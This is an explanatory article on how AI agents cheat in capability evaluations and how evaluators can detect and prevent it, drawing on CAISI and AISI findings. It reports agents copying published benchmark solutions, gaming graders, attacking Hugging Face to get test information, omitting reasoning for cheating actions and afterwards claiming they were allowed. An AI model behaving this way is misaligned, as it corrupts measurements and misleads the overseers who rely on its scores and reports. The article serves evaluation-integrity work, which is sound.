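When CAISI ran the Cybench challenges, some agents found published solutions online and submitted the answers. CAISI counts this as cheating because the challenges are meant to measure hacking skill, but it had not told agents in the instructions that they couldn't look up solutions.

What evaluators can conclude from a search depends on the instructions.

| Instructions about searching | If the agent finds and submits a published solution |
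|---|---|
| Forbidden | The score is not evidence of hacking skill, and the agent broke a rule |
| Not mentioned | The score is not evidence of hacking skill, and says little about whether the agent follows rules |
| Allowed | The agent did nothing wrong, but the evaluator has tested searching instead of hacking |

An examiner would face the same problem if a student used a phone in an exam whose rules did not mention phones. The examiner could discount the answer but would have a weak case for punishing the student.

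Anthropic raised a similar objection after AISI found unauthorised actions by agents in another set of tests. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* quotes Anthropic as saying that the prompts set no specific restrictions on how agents should use the internet. The company also said that the tests had removed safeguards and so did not represent its production models. The lack of restrictions is a reasonable objection to treating the actions as disobedience, but it is less relevant to whether such actions could cause harm, because users' instructions are often incomplete too.

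A rule can also be too broad. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench barred agents from looking up any more information about the security flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and inspect the affected program. The new instructions allow agents to inspect the program but forbid looking up analyses of the flaw. They also state that an agent will fail if it produces the required result without using that flaw. These changes, together with similar ones to other benchmarks, reduced false alarms from the reviewer models, presumably because the rules were clearer.

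Unclear conditions also make scores from different evaluators hard to compare. CAISI had allowed internet access when it ran SWE-bench Verified, but learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had not. It recommends that benchmark developers specify what access agents should have and what rules they should be given.

### Which measures work on agents

Restricting access works for agents as it does for students, because it does not depend on the test taker following instructions. An agent with no internet connection cannot copy an answer from a website. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and, in its cybersecurity tests, limits internet access to installing software packages and using approved sites.

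Carrigan's objection about large classes matters less for agents, since evaluators can reuse the same closed environment for every model. But restricting access can remove legitimate help, so offline testing is best for tasks that agents can complete without the internet. To test web research, evaluators have to leave the web open and use narrower measures, such as blocking certain sites or keeping the questions private.

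A network restriction also does little to prevent grader gaming, because the weakness is in the scoring. Evaluators can stop agents from changing the files used to score them, and check solutions with extra tests that the agents have not seen. These measures resemble keeping the answer key out of the exam room. They have to withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face to obtain information about the test. The Decoder links this incident to AISI's findings.

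There is much less reason to expect punishment to deter an agent than a student. A student may obey because she fears expulsion, but a model with fixed parameters does not carry a penalty from one test to the next. A threat in the instructions could still change what the model does, because the wording of a prompt can affect its output. In its old CVE-Bench prompt, CAISI warned agents that they would be monitored and would "fail the interview" if they looked up prohibited information. In the new prompt, it states the rules more plainly. CAISI doesn't report whether either version reduced cheating, but evaluators could test the threat's effect by running the same agents with and without it.

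Appeals to honour or reputation also lack the basis they have with humans. Princeton's code depended on students' respect for a promise and on their standing among classmates. An agent can produce a pledge on request, but it has no standing among classmates to lose, so the pledge is not evidence that it will comply. An integrity reminder might still work as an instruction, as a threat might, and evaluators could test it the same way.

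Clear rules are worth including because they take almost no effort to add and rule out one innocent explanation for a violation. They are not enough by themselves. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. Evaluators can enforce a rule by discarding runs that broke it or by having a second model mark them as failures. Developers can also train models not to cheat, which changes the behaviour rather than penalising it. AISI considers this a more fundamental remedy but warns that it may not be easy, since evaluators reported similar cheating more than a year earlier.

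Transcripts give evaluators far more evidence than examiners get from a finished exam paper. Publishing transcripts also lets outsiders check for problems that the evaluator missed. Users of SWE-bench Verified did this when they found a loophole and checked earlier logs to assess its effect.

A transcript is much weaker evidence of why an agent acted. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classified as cheating, because the model determines when to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said that the action had been allowed. AISI thinks these claims may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

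Evaluators can correct a score without determining the model's intent, but they need better evidence of intent to conclude that the model is deceptive. One way to get it is to repeat the task with an explicit rule against searching. If the model stops searching, it had probably treated the absence of a rule as permission. If it continues, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, though the evaluator still has to check that the new rule is clear.
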